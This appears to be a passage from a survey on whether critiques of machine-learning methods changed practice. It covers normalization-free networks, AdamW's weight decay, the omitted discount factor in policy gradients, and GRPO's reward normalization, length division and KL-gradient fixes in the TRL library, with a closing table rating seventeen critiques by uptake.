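$$\mu = \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n x_k, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n (x_k-\mu)^2 .$$

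In a language model, this happens separately for each token (a word or piece of a word). The result doesn't depend on what else is in the batch, and it is the same in training and in use.

Layer normalization suits text because it adjusts each token by itself. Sentences differ in length, so a batch may contain few examples that reach the later positions, and averages across the batch at those positions would be unreliable. Averaging over positions as well would leak information about later words into the prediction of earlier ones through the mean and variance. The activations of different tokens also vary widely in scale, as Chen and colleagues note. And very large models run on many machines, which would have to exchange data to compute statistics for the whole batch.

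Many developers have since simplified the formula further. RMSNorm, from 2019, skips the subtraction of the mean and divides by the root mean square:

$$\hat x_k = \frac{x_k}{\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n x_j^2+\varepsilon}} .$$

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, list T5, LLaMA, Mistral, Qwen, InternLM and DeepSeek among the language models that use it.

### Networks without normalization

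A better explanation of batch normalization might let people get its benefits without its drawbacks. Many people wanted this. Wu's *Devils in BatchNorm* quotes a 2018 interview in which LeCun called the method a "necessary evil" that everybody uses and everybody is trying to replace.

In 2021 Andrew Brock and colleagues trained accurate image classifiers, called NFNets, without any normalization of activations. They identified the benefits of batch normalization and reproduced them by other means. They built partly on an analysis by Soham De and Samuel Smith, two of Brock's co-authors, which had shown that batch normalization makes each block of a residual network pass its input on almost unchanged early in training. This keeps very deep networks trainable. Brock and colleagues got a similar effect by choosing the initial settings carefully and normalizing the weights. They also clipped gradients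 that were large compared with the weights, which guards against the explosive updates that Bjorck and colleagues had described. The new design did come from a better understanding of batch normalization, but that understanding came from studying how signals pass through deep networks, and the refutation of internal covariate shift played little visible part.

Zhu and colleagues, who include LeCun, got their idea by looking at trained transformers. They plotted the outputs of layer normalization against its inputs and found S-shaped curves. Most values went through almost linearly, while the few extreme ones got squashed. They replaced the whole layer with a function of that shape, Dynamic Tanh:

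$$\mathrm{DyT}(x) = \gamma\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta,$$

where the network learns $\alpha$. This function needs no mean or variance. Without the squashing, training diverged. During training $\alpha$ closely followed the inverse of the standard deviation of the activations, so the network had learned part of what normalization would have computed.

Chen and colleagues then tested which features of the curve matter. The best functions were centered on zero, bounded, responsive to small inputs, and always rising or always falling. They searched among such functions and found Derf, which replaces tanh with the error function, a similar curve from statistics, and adds a learned shift. The table gives their comparison, where higher is better in the first two rows and lower is better in the others.

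| Test | Layer normalization | Dynamic Tanh | Derf |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy, smaller vision transformer | 82.3% | 82.5% | 82.8% |
| ImageNet accuracy, larger vision transformer | 83.1% | 83.6% | 83.8% |
| Distance of generated images from real ones | 19.94 | 20.83 | 18.92 |
| Loss of a speech model | 1.92 | 1.91 | 1.90 |
| Loss of a small language model (GPT-2) | 2.94 | 2.97 | 2.94 |

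Every model had a slightly higher training loss with Derf than with normalization, so Derf's advantage doesn't come from easier optimization. Chen and colleagues think Derf generalizes better because it cannot adapt to the statistics of the data.

The evidence for large language models is thinner. The only language model on which Chen and colleagues tested Derf had 124 million parameters, and Derf tied with layer normalization. Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, and Dynamic Tanh matched RMSNorm at every size. It also shortened training steps by about 8% on the smallest model. But they had to tune the starting value of $\alpha$ for each size, and larger models needed smaller values. Dynamic Tanh also worked poorly as a replacement for batch normalization in older residual networks, where the search for an explanation had begun.

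In March 2025 Zhu and colleagues wrote that virtually all modern networks still used normalization layers. A company training a large model has little reason to change a working component for a few percent more speed, especially when a failed run is expensive.

The critique of internal covariate shift rates level 1 on the uptake scale because it changed the explanation of batch normalization but not the method itself. Textbooks that dropped the old explanation cite the critics, which is strong evidence that the critique led to the change. It is a borderline case of a theoretical critique, because the decisive evidence was experimental and the theorems mainly support the replacement explanation. Normalization-free networks give practitioners a new option, but their designers were responding to practical drawbacks of normalization that users had complained about before anyone refuted the explanation.

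## Updates that do not follow their stated objective

The critiques in this section concern the formulas used in training, whereas critics of batch normalization disputed only the explanation of why it works. In each case, the training code either follows a direction that is not the gradient of the function it is supposed to increase or decrease, or has a setting that does not do what its name describes.

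Random error from small batches doesn't count as failing to follow the objective, because it tends to cancel over many steps. If the average update points in the wrong direction, a larger sample estimates that direction more precisely but doesn't correct it.

An update that does not follow its objective's gradient may still work well enough, because a small step in any direction less than 90 degrees from the gradient improves the objective. Nota and Thomas (2020) point out in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that temporal-difference learning generally does not follow the gradient of any function, yet converges to a reasonable answer with linear value estimates and on-policy data.

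### Weight decay in Adam

Practitioners often discourage large weights by adding the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss. Its gradient is $\lambda\theta$, so a plain gradient step becomes

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,(g_t + \lambda\theta_t) = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\, g_t .$$

Weight decay shrinks every weight by the same fraction $\eta\lambda$ at each step. With plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding an L2 penalty to the loss, and many libraries used one setting for both.

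With Adam they differ. Adam divides each gradient by $\sqrt{v}$, the root of its running average of squared gradients, and if the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient too. Leaving out momentum and the tiny constant $\varepsilon$, the step for weight $i$ is

$$-\eta\,\frac{g_i + \lambda\theta_i}{\sqrt{v_i}},$$

so the weight shrinks by the fraction $\eta\lambda/\sqrt{v_i}$. Weights with a history of large gradients therefore decay slowly, and weights with small gradients decay fast.

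Suppose two weights start at 1, with $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.01$. Their gradients alternate in sign and average zero, so only the penalty moves the weights systematically. The table shows their approximate values after 10,000 steps.

| Typical size of the gradient | Adam with the penalty in the loss | Decay applied separately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.90 |

Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter pointed this out in 2017 and proposed AdamW, which takes the penalty out of the loss and shrinks the weights in a separate term:

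$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon} - \eta\lambda\,\theta_t .$$

Strictly speaking, Adam with the penalty does pursue its stated objective, since it can settle only where the gradient of the penalized loss is zero. It just doesn't decay the weights evenly, as the name of the setting promised. AdamW does, but it gives up the fixed objective. For Adam's rescaling to produce a decay of $\lambda\theta_i$, the penalty in the loss would have to be

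$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \sqrt{v_i}\,\theta_i^2 ,$$

which changes whenever $v$ does. The repair therefore moved practice further from a well-defined objective.

People adopted AdamW because it worked better. On CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with small images, Loshchilov and Hutter reported a relative improvement of about 15% in test error over Adam with the penalty. The best value of $\lambda$ also depended less on the learning rate, which made both easier to tune. Unlike AMSGrad, AdamW needs no extra memory, and it takes hardly any extra code.

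The change spread to well-known training recipes. Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 used AdamW (see the section on Adam). The BERT and GPT-3 papers call their optimizer Adam, but the code Google released with BERT applies the decay separately. According to a comment there, adding squared weights to the loss is the wrong way to do weight decay with Adam, because the penalty interacts with $m$ and $v$. The GPT-3 paper cites Loshchilov and Hutter for its weight decay.

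Counting uses of AdamW can also overstate how widely decoupled weight decay has been adopted. An early 2025 version of Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a manual page for TRL, a library for training language models with reinforcement learning and related methods, lists AdamW as the default optimizer but sets the weight decay to zero, which makes AdamW identical to Adam. PyTorch offers AdamW as a separate optimizer, and its ordinary Adam still adds the weight-decay penalty to the gradient unless the user chooses otherwise.

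This critique rates level 3 on the uptake scale (a changed default) for large language model training recipes. The evidence that it caused the change is strong, because the change matches the proposed repair exactly and the BERT code records the reason.

### The omitted discount factor

In reinforcement learning, policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters of the policy directly to raise the expected reward. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the usual stated objective is

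$$J_\gamma = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Big],$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$. Its gradient is

$$\nabla J_\gamma = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, Q_\gamma(S_t,A_t)\,\nabla \ln \pi(A_t \mid S_t)\Big].$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$, and $Q_\gamma$ is the expected discounted reward from that point on.

Discounting enters this formula twice. Inside $Q_\gamma$, it makes a reward count less the longer after the action it arrives. The outer factor $\gamma^t$ makes an action count less the later it occurs in the episode. Most code omits the outer factor. There is a practical case for omitting it, because with $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor falls to 0.0066 by step 500, so an agent trained with the correct update would learn almost nothing from the later part of a long game.

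The shortened update might still have been the gradient of some other sensible objective, and for several years nobody knew whether it was. Nota and Thomas proved that in general it is not the gradient of any function. In their example, the agent makes two decisions. With probability $p_1$ it continues to a second state, and otherwise the episode ends. In the second state it collects a reward of 1 with probability $p_2$ and nothing otherwise. Each probability depends on its own parameter, and the shortened update is

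$$F_1 = \gamma\, p_2\,\frac{dp_1}{d\theta_1}, \qquad F_2 = p_1\,\frac{dp_2}{d\theta_2}.$$

The gradient of the discounted objective, $\gamma p_1p_2$, has a factor of $\gamma$ in both components, while the gradient of the undiscounted objective, $p_1p_2$, has no such factor. The shortened update has the factor in only one component, so it matches neither gradient.

If the update were the gradient of some function, following it around a closed loop would return that function to its starting value. Suppose $p_1$ and $p_2$ both start at 0. Raising $p_1$ to 1 leaves the value unchanged. Raising $p_2$ to 1 then adds 1, lowering $p_1$ back to 0 subtracts $\gamma$, and lowering $p_2$ back to 0 changes nothing. The loop adds $1-\gamma$ in total, so the update is not the gradient of any function. (The probabilities never reach exactly 0 or 1, but they can come as close as we like.) Nota and Thomas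 prove the same result by comparing mixed second derivatives.

In this example the fault is harmless, because both components of the update are positive and the agent learns to continue and collect the reward. But the paper also gives an example with the worst possible result. It has $\gamma = 0$, so the agent considers only the next reward, and one parameter sets the probability $p$ of choosing action A in every state.

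| Policy | Reward in the first state | Reward in the second state | Later reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | −2 | 100 | 99 |
| Always B | −1 | 2 | −100 | −99 |

Action A gives a higher total reward and a higher first reward than B. However, each state contributes $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the immediate rewards of A and B. This contribution is $2p(1-p)$ in the first state and $-4p(1-p)$ in the second, so the sum is negative and the agent learns always to choose B, which is the worst policy under both the discounted and the undiscounted objective. With the outer factor, the second state would contribute nothing when $\gamma = 0$, and the agent would learn to choose A.

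A discount factor of zero is unrealistic, but Nota and Thomas say that similar examples exist for 0.99 if episodes are long. The example also depends on one parameter controlling the policy's behavior in both states, but states share parameters whenever a neural network computes the policy.

### Claims in the literature and continued use

Nota and Thomas then checked how researchers had described their own updates. To avoid choosing papers by hand, they took all eight policy-gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular library. None of the eight applied the outer factor explicitly, and only one of the accompanying papers acknowledged this. Two papers contained false claims about gradients, including the one on A3C, which had about 2,900 citations by February 2020. A third, on SAC, overstated what an earlier analysis had proved, and three others contained statements that Nota and Thomas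 considered misleading.

A revision from October 2026 limits the theorem's conclusions to updates that the agent computes from complete episodes under its current policy. SAC, for example, reuses old experience and adds a term that rewards randomness, so the theorem doesn't apply to its full update.

Omitting the factor also has some theoretical support. Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, compared the shortened update with the gradient of the undiscounted objective, which is often what people care about. The two differ by at most a constant times $1-\gamma$. In the example with two decisions, one component is off by 1% when $\gamma = 0.99$. If $\gamma$ rises toward 1 fast enough as the learning rate falls, training converges to a point where the undiscounted gradient is zero.

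This result doesn't apply to training with a fixed $\gamma$. The constant in the proof can also grow exponentially with episode length, so the proof gives no useful limit on the error at $\gamma = 0.99$. But the result makes the omission look like a reasonable approximation rather than a mistake.

The critique rates level 1 because it changed explanations but not the usual algorithms. In 2022, Nota called the shortened update widely used. The 2026 revision still says that methods without the factor work well in practice, and that the reason is an open question. Restoring the factor would also make it hard to learn from late steps again, so practitioners had little reason to do it.

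### How GRPO weights questions

Training a language model on problems with checkable answers usually involves a single reward at the end and no discounting, so the outer factor is 1 and omitting it does not change the update. But a popular method for this training departs from its objective in other ways.

Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in 2024, and DeepSeek used it to train R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. GRPO simplifies proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient method that needs a second network to estimate values. For each question, the model instead writes a group of $G$ answers, and a checker gives each a reward $R_i$, typically 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The advantage of answer $i$ compares its reward with the group's:

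$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)} .$$

Training then raises

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big),$$

where $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$ and $r_{i,t}$ is the probability of its token $t$ under the current model, divided by the probability under the model that wrote the answer. Clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio far from 1.

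The objective is to increase the expected reward, which here means the share of correct answers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that two of the divisions in these formulas do not belong in the gradient of that objective. Subtracting the mean is legitimate because it reduces noise and only rescales the average update.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. If $k$ of $G$ answers are correct, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. The table gives the result for a group of eight answers.

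| Correct answers | Standard deviation | Advantage of a correct answer without the division | With the division | Advantage of a wrong answer with the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.875 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.125 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

GRPO divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, which triples it when one or seven of eight sampled answers are correct but only doubles it when four are. Questions that are very hard or very easy for the model therefore get more weight than the objective calls for.

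Evenly split questions still get the largest updates if other things are equal. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derived this by writing $\sigma$ for the standard deviation and $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ for the average gradients of the log-probabilities of correct and wrong answers. Leaving out clipping and the division by length, the update for one question is

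$$\sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

with the division by $\sigma$, and $\sigma^2(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$ without it. For the same difference in parentheses, a question with one correct answer out of eight gets an update 66% as large as an evenly split question with the division, and 44% as large without it.

In this case the altered update is the gradient of another function, at least for very large groups. If $p$ is the chance that the model answers a question correctly, dividing by the standard deviation turns $\nabla p$ into

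$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\, 2\arcsin\sqrt{p} .$$

Bay and Yearick credit Thrampoulidis and colleagues with this result. Under the arcsine objective, improving from 1% to 2% counts about four times as much as improving from 50% to 51%. Someone who wants a model to improve on hard problems might choose this objective deliberately, but it gives the same extra weight to problems the model already solves 98% of the time.

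Small groups limit the effect, because a group produces no update when its answers are all right or all wrong. When a model solves a problem 5% of the time, two thirds of groups of eight contain no correct answer. On Big-Math, a set of about 216,000 problems with measured success rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would produce no update. They also calculate that the division raises the hardest and easiest problems' share of the total gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%.

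### Why wrong answers get longer

The division by length $|o_i|$ changes which answers the model prefers. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the gradient of the expected reward gives every token in an answer the full advantage:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} A\,\nabla \ln \pi(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\Big],$$

where $q$ is the question and $o_{<t}$ is the answer so far. GRPO divides this sum by the answer's own length.

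If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000, GRPO applies −0.01 to each token of the short answer and −0.001 to each token of the long one. It also reinforces each token of a short correct answer more strongly than each token of a long correct one. Over many steps, training therefore favors long wrong answers and short correct ones.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of R1, by reinforcement learning alone. Its answers grew longer throughout training, and many people took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect on its work. Liu and colleagues argue that part of the growth may come from the division by length.

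"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" also reports that five open-source implementations of PPO divide each answer's loss by the answer's length, as GRPO does, although PPO's formula doesn't include this division. Some of this code predates GRPO. The paper suggests that programmers may have carried the habit over from pretraining, where every training text fills a context of the same length and dividing by that length only rescales the loss. Model answers vary in length, so dividing by their length introduces a bias.

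Liu and colleagues named their repair Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". It drops the standard deviation and divides by a constant, such as the maximum answer length, instead of each answer's length. They compared it with GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. At first, answers got longer as the reward rose under both methods. As progress slowed, GRPO's answers kept getting longer, while Dr. GRPO's did not grow excessively. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers on test problems were also much shorter, with no loss of accuracy.

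The headline result, 43.3% on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam with a 7-billion-parameter model, is weaker evidence for the repair because it came from a whole training recipe, including a base model that was already good at mathematics.

### TRL before and after the critique

Readers can use TRL's manual to see what the maintainers changed. The table shows the default settings of TRL's GRPO code. Liu and colleagues' paper is dated 21 March 2025.

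| Version of TRL | What the loss is divided by | Division by standard deviation | Weight of the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14, early 2025 | Each answer's own length | On, no option to turn it off | 0.04 |
| Release from spring 2025 | Each answer's own length | On, optional | 0.04 |
| Development version, April 2025 | Number of tokens in the local batch | On, optional | 0.04 |
| Development version, June 2026 | Number of tokens in the whole batch | On, optional | 0 |

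The spring 2025 version of Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* had already added an option to turn off division by the standard deviation, and it cites the recommendation to do so. By April, the development version no longer divided by each answer's length, citing Liu and colleagues' paper as the reason. It also labels the original GRPO loss "not recommended". The default changed within weeks of the critique, which is rare in the historical record.

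However, the maintainers did not make the proposed constant the default. Dividing by the number of tokens in the batch gives every token the same weight, whichever answer it belongs to. DAPO, a variant of GRPO from March 2025, uses this rule, and its developers had also noticed that GRPO penalizes long answers too little. According to the manual, Liu and colleagues showed that the rule reduces the length bias without removing it. A longer wrong answer still raises the total number of tokens, which slightly weakens the training signal from every answer in the batch, including the penalty for the wrong answer.

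TRL still divided by the standard deviation by default in June 2026. Its example for reproducing Dr. GRPO, in Hugging Face's *Paper Index* from August 2026, selects the Dr. GRPO loss but doesn't turn off the division. Unless the default had changed since June, a user who copied the example would get only half of the fix. EasyDeL, another training library, uses the same names and defaults for both settings, so its developers may have followed TRL.

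TRL's maintainers have a plausible reason to keep dividing by the standard deviation of each question's rewards. Users write their own reward functions, whose scales can differ. One example in the manual scores an answer by how far its length is from 20 characters. The June 2026 version of Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* warns that without the division, the size of the updates depends directly on the scale of the rewards. As a compromise, it offers the option of dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which controls the scale without favoring particular questions.

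### Small differences in later tests

If both divisions did serious damage, removing them should raise accuracy noticeably. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) tested this by training a one-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems for 80 steps, using groups of eight. Standard GRPO reached 52.6% with one random seed, and Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% with two. The average scores of four variants ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%, and two seeds of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points. Dr. GRPO did slightly better than standard GRPO, but the difference was about as large as the variation between seeds.

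This experiment is a weak test of the length bias. In a longer run of Hou's standard setup, the average answer grew from about 107 tokens to at most 136, whereas reasoning models may write thousands. The experiment is a fairer test of dividing by the standard deviation, and its results give no strong reason to prefer either version.

Bay and Yearick found a possible drawback to removing that division. In a simulation with 6,000 artificial questions, GRPO improved on the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled, as one would expect from the arcsine objective. This suggests that the "bias" might sometimes be useful.

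Hou also argues that the division helps training tolerate errors by the checker. When the checker randomly reversed 10% of its verdicts, training kept 91% and 106% of the usual gain in two runs. Hou attributes this partly to the standard deviation exactly cancelling the shrinkage in the rewards. But the cancellation isn't exact. If half the answers are correct, the reversals reduce the average difference in reward between correct and wrong answers from 1 to 0.8, while the typical standard deviation stays at about 0.5. Adam can compensate for a uniform reduction in the gradient with or without the division.

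The part of the critique about length rates level 3, a changed default. Its attribution is fairly strong because TRL's manual cites the paper directly, though DAPO supplied the replacement and deserves some of the credit. The part about the standard deviation rates level 2, an optional setting, with strong attribution.

### An unbiased estimate with a biased gradient

The original GRPO objective also includes a penalty that keeps the model close to a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the current model $\pi$ and the reference $\rho$,

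$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho) = \sum_x \pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\rho(x)},$$

which is zero when they agree. Adding up the terms for every possible token would be expensive, so GRPO estimates the penalty from the tokens the model happened to write.

The obvious estimate for a sampled token is $\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\rho(x)}$. Its average over samples is exactly the KL divergence, but its gradient is useless. If code differentiates the estimate while treating the sampled tokens as fixed, the average gradient is

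$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,\nabla\ln\pi(x) = \sum_x \nabla\pi(x) = \nabla 1 = 0 .$$

The penalty would have the right value and no systematic effect on training. This happens because changing the parameters also changes how often the model writes each token. For any estimate $k(x)$, the product rule gives

$$\nabla \sum_x \pi(x)\,k(x) = \sum_x k(x)\,\nabla\pi(x) + \sum_x \pi(x)\,\nabla k(x),$$

and code that treats the samples as fixed computes only the last sum.

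GRPO uses a different estimate, which John Schulman recommended in 2020:

$$k(x) = \frac{\rho(x)}{\pi(x)} - \ln\frac{\rho(x)}{\pi(x)} - 1 .$$

This estimator also averages to the KL divergence, $\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)$, but it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample. With the samples held fixed, its average gradient is $-\sum_x \rho(x)\nabla\ln\pi(x)$, which is the gradient of $\text{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)$, the divergence with the two models swapped. The code therefore reports $\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)$ but minimizes $\text{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)$.

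When the models are close, the two gradients are nearly equal, which may be why the error was easy to miss. They differ greatly when the current model now gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under the reference model. Suppose there are only two tokens, and the first has probability 0.01 under the current model and 0.5 under the reference. Let one parameter $\theta$ control the first token's probability under the current model through the sigmoid function.

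| | Correct gradient | GRPO's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −0.046 | −0.49 |
| When the model writes the rare token | −3.9 | −48.5 |

GRPO's average push toward the reference model is about 11 times too strong. Nearly all of it comes from the one sample in a hundred that contains the rare token, which also makes training noisier. The push from a single sample containing that token grows without limit as the token's probability under the current model approaches zero.

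DeepSeek corrected this in its V3.2 model, which it released in December 2025. The correction multiplies the estimate by $\pi(x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(x)$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote the answer, and differentiates the product. Even when the two models are identical and the ratio is 1, the gradient of the ratio is not zero, and it supplies the missing sum. The terms with $\rho/\pi$ then cancel, and each sampled token contributes

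$$\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\rho(x)}\,\nabla\ln\pi(x),$$

which gives the correct column in the table.

The correction is still incomplete for whole answers. It gives the right gradient for each token given the text before it, but leaves out how an early token affects the penalties on later ones. Policy-gradient methods without the outer discount factor similarly leave out some of actions' effect on later states.

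According to DeepSeek's report on V3.2, the old gradient made updates noisy and training unstable. DeepSeek changed the gradient at the same time as it made other changes, such as ignoring some outdated wrong answers, so we can't tell from the model's performance how much the new gradient helped.

In TRL, the correction is an option that was off by default in June 2026, so someone who turned on the KL penalty and changed nothing else would get the old gradient. But most users had no reason to turn on the correction, because TRL had by then set the penalty's weight to zero by default. According to the manual, it did so because several studies found the penalty unnecessary. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory the reference model would use. Liu and colleagues add that the penalty mattered more when the reward came from a learned model than when it came from a program that checks answers,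 because a learned model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on.

TRL corrects a different bias by default. Many users generate answers with vLLM, a fast program that computes slightly different probabilities than the training code does for the same model. The model therefore trains on answers from a slightly different policy, and the manual cites several reports that this destabilizes training. When vLLM is used, TRL discards answers for which the two sets of probabilities differ too much.

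The KL critique rates level 2, an optional setting. The attribution is strong because TRL's manual cites the DeepSeek-V3.2 paper when it describes the option. DeepSeek also changed its own recipe, which would be level 3 for one company. Removing the KL penalty is a more common change and also avoids the biased gradient, but people made it for other reasons.

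## How many critiques changed practice, and what those had in common

The maintainers of TRL responded to critiques of GRPO within weeks or months. Users of Q-learning took more than twenty years to correct its overestimated values, and maintainers of the main boosting libraries kept convex losses despite Long and Servedio's theorem. The table lists all seventeen rated critiques. Delay is the time from publication to a change in a setting or recipe, so level 1 critiques have no delay value. For level 1 critiques, attribution refers only to the change in explanations.

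| Critique | Kind | Year | Level | Delay | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer perceptrons can't compute some functions | Limit on what the method can represent, close to inconsistency | 1969 | 4 | None, as the decline began earlier | Weak |
| Big neural networks have no useful bound on new errors | Missing guarantee | 1992 | 3 | About 5 years | Partial |
| Q-learning overestimates values | Biased estimator | 1993 | 3 | 22 to 25 years | Strong |
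| Adam decays weights unevenly | Update differs from objective | 2017 | 3 | About 1 year | Strong |
| GAN training circles the solution | Non-convergence | 2018 | 3 | About 1 year | Fairly strong |
| GRPO favors long wrong answers | Update differs from objective | 2025 | 3 | Weeks | Fairly strong |
| AdaBoost may be inconsistent if run forever | Inconsistency | 2004 | 2 | About 1 year | Weak |
| Grid search wastes trials | Inefficiency, close to a counterexample | 2012 | 2 | Not known | Partial |
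| Adam can fail to converge | Non-convergence | 2018 | 2 | Not known | Strong |
| GRPO weights questions unevenly | Update differs from objective | 2025 | 2 | Weeks | Strong |
| GRPO's KL penalty has the wrong gradient | Update differs from objective | 2025 | 2 | At most 6 months | Strong |
| Value estimates can diverge | Non-convergence | 1995 | 1 | – | Fairly strong |
| Margins don't explain AdaBoost's accuracy | Refuted explanation | 1999 | 1 | – | Fairly strong |
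| Noisy labels defeat boosting with convex losses | Counterexample | 2008 | 1 | – | Strong |
| Batch normalization doesn't work by reducing covariate shift | Refuted explanation | 2018 | 1 | – | Strong |
| Policy-gradient code omits a discount factor | Update differs from objective | 2020 | 1 | – | Partial |
| The Wasserstein GAN doesn't approximate its distance | Refuted explanation | 2021 | 1 | – | Partial |

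Six of the seventeen critiques, or 35%, reached level 3 or above. Several of these ratings could reasonably be different, so the next table shows how the share changes under different ratings.

| Way of counting | Level 3 or above | Share |
|---|---|---|
| As rated | 6 of 17 | 35% |
| Only changes with at least fairly strong attribution | 4 of 17 | 24% |
| The same, without changes limited to one library or one family of models | 2 of 17 | 12% |
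| The three GRPO critiques as a single case | 6 of 15 | 40% |
| DeepSeek's own correction of the KL gradient as a changed default | 7 of 17 | 41% |
| The same, with the move from grids to Bayesian optimization also as a changed default | 8 of 17 | 47% |

A fair range for the share of critiques that changed practice is 24% to 41%. The 24% figure excludes the GAN penalty and GRPO's length correction, which is harsh, and the 41% figure includes an assumed but unmeasured shift away from grids. Even if the seventeen critiques were a random sample, six successes would be compatible with a true share of about 17% to 59%.

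The seventeen critiques in the table are not a random sample. People remember them because somebody argued about them, cited them or acted on them, and none rates level 0. Papers with a correct proof and no readers must exist, but no citation or debate leads to them. If there were nine such papers for every critique in the table, the share that changed practice would fall from 35% to 3.5%.

Some successes are missing too, because a programmer who notices a wrong gradient and fixes it immediately doesn't write a paper about it. The GRPO critiques are easy to trace only because TRL's manual cites the reasons for its changes. A library with less careful documentation could have made the same changes without any record of why.

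The kind of critique seems to affect whether practice changes. The three critiques that refuted an explanation all stayed at level 1, partly by definition, because refuting an explanation doesn't give anyone something to do differently. Of the six critiques about biased estimates or updates that don't follow their objective, three changed a default and two added an option. These critiques concern a particular line of code and usually include a replacement for it.

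### Most proposals of any kind go unused

To judge whether a success rate of one in three is high for critiques, we need to know how often practitioners adopt new ideas about training in general.

Critiques of optimizers have rarely changed practice. Schmidt and colleagues listed more than a hundred optimizers for deep learning and more than twenty families of rules for changing the learning rate during training. The fifteen optimizers in their benchmark accounted for over 96% of the mentions they counted in 2020. In 53,760 training runs, no optimizer was clearly better than Adam across the test problems, and trying several optimizers at their default settings worked about as well as tuning one. They concluded that "there are now enough optimizers" and asked researchers to look for larger improvements.

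Changes to network design fare little better. For *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of proposed changes to the transformer in one codebase and compared each with a 223-million-parameter baseline, using the same tasks and training settings. Most changes gave no meaningful improvement. Those that helped tended to be small, such as a different activation function, to make the model larger or slower, or to come from people who had worked in the same codebase. To rule out programming errors, Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of twelve techniques to check the code. Six replied, all confirming that it was correct.

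Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes. They trained each 1.2-billion-parameter model on 23 billion tokens and averaged its results on twelve tests. They also trained the baseline three times with different random seeds to measure how much scores vary by chance. Six changes beat the baseline by more than twice that variation. Only two remained after a correction for making 19 comparisons, and training with one of those crashed in all three attempts on a 3-billion-parameter model.

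That leaves one or two successes out of 19, or 5% to 11%. Zhao and colleagues didn't tune the settings for each change, so some might do better with tuning. They also chose the changes to cover different parts of the network, not at random. Their study measured whether a change works, while the uptake scale measures whether people use it. We therefore can't conclude that critiques do better than other proposals. The high share in the first table may come entirely from choosing famous critiques.

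A benchmark from September 2025 helps explain why practitioners distrust new methods. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten rivals, many of which were claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Much of that advantage came from weak baselines. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe from the GPT-3 paper made a 100-million-parameter model train twice as fast with AdamW. When every optimizer was tuned thoroughly, the largest speedup over AdamW was 1.4 times, and it shrank to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. Rankings could also reverse near the end of training, when the learning rate falls, so stopping a comparison early can make the wrong optimizer look best.

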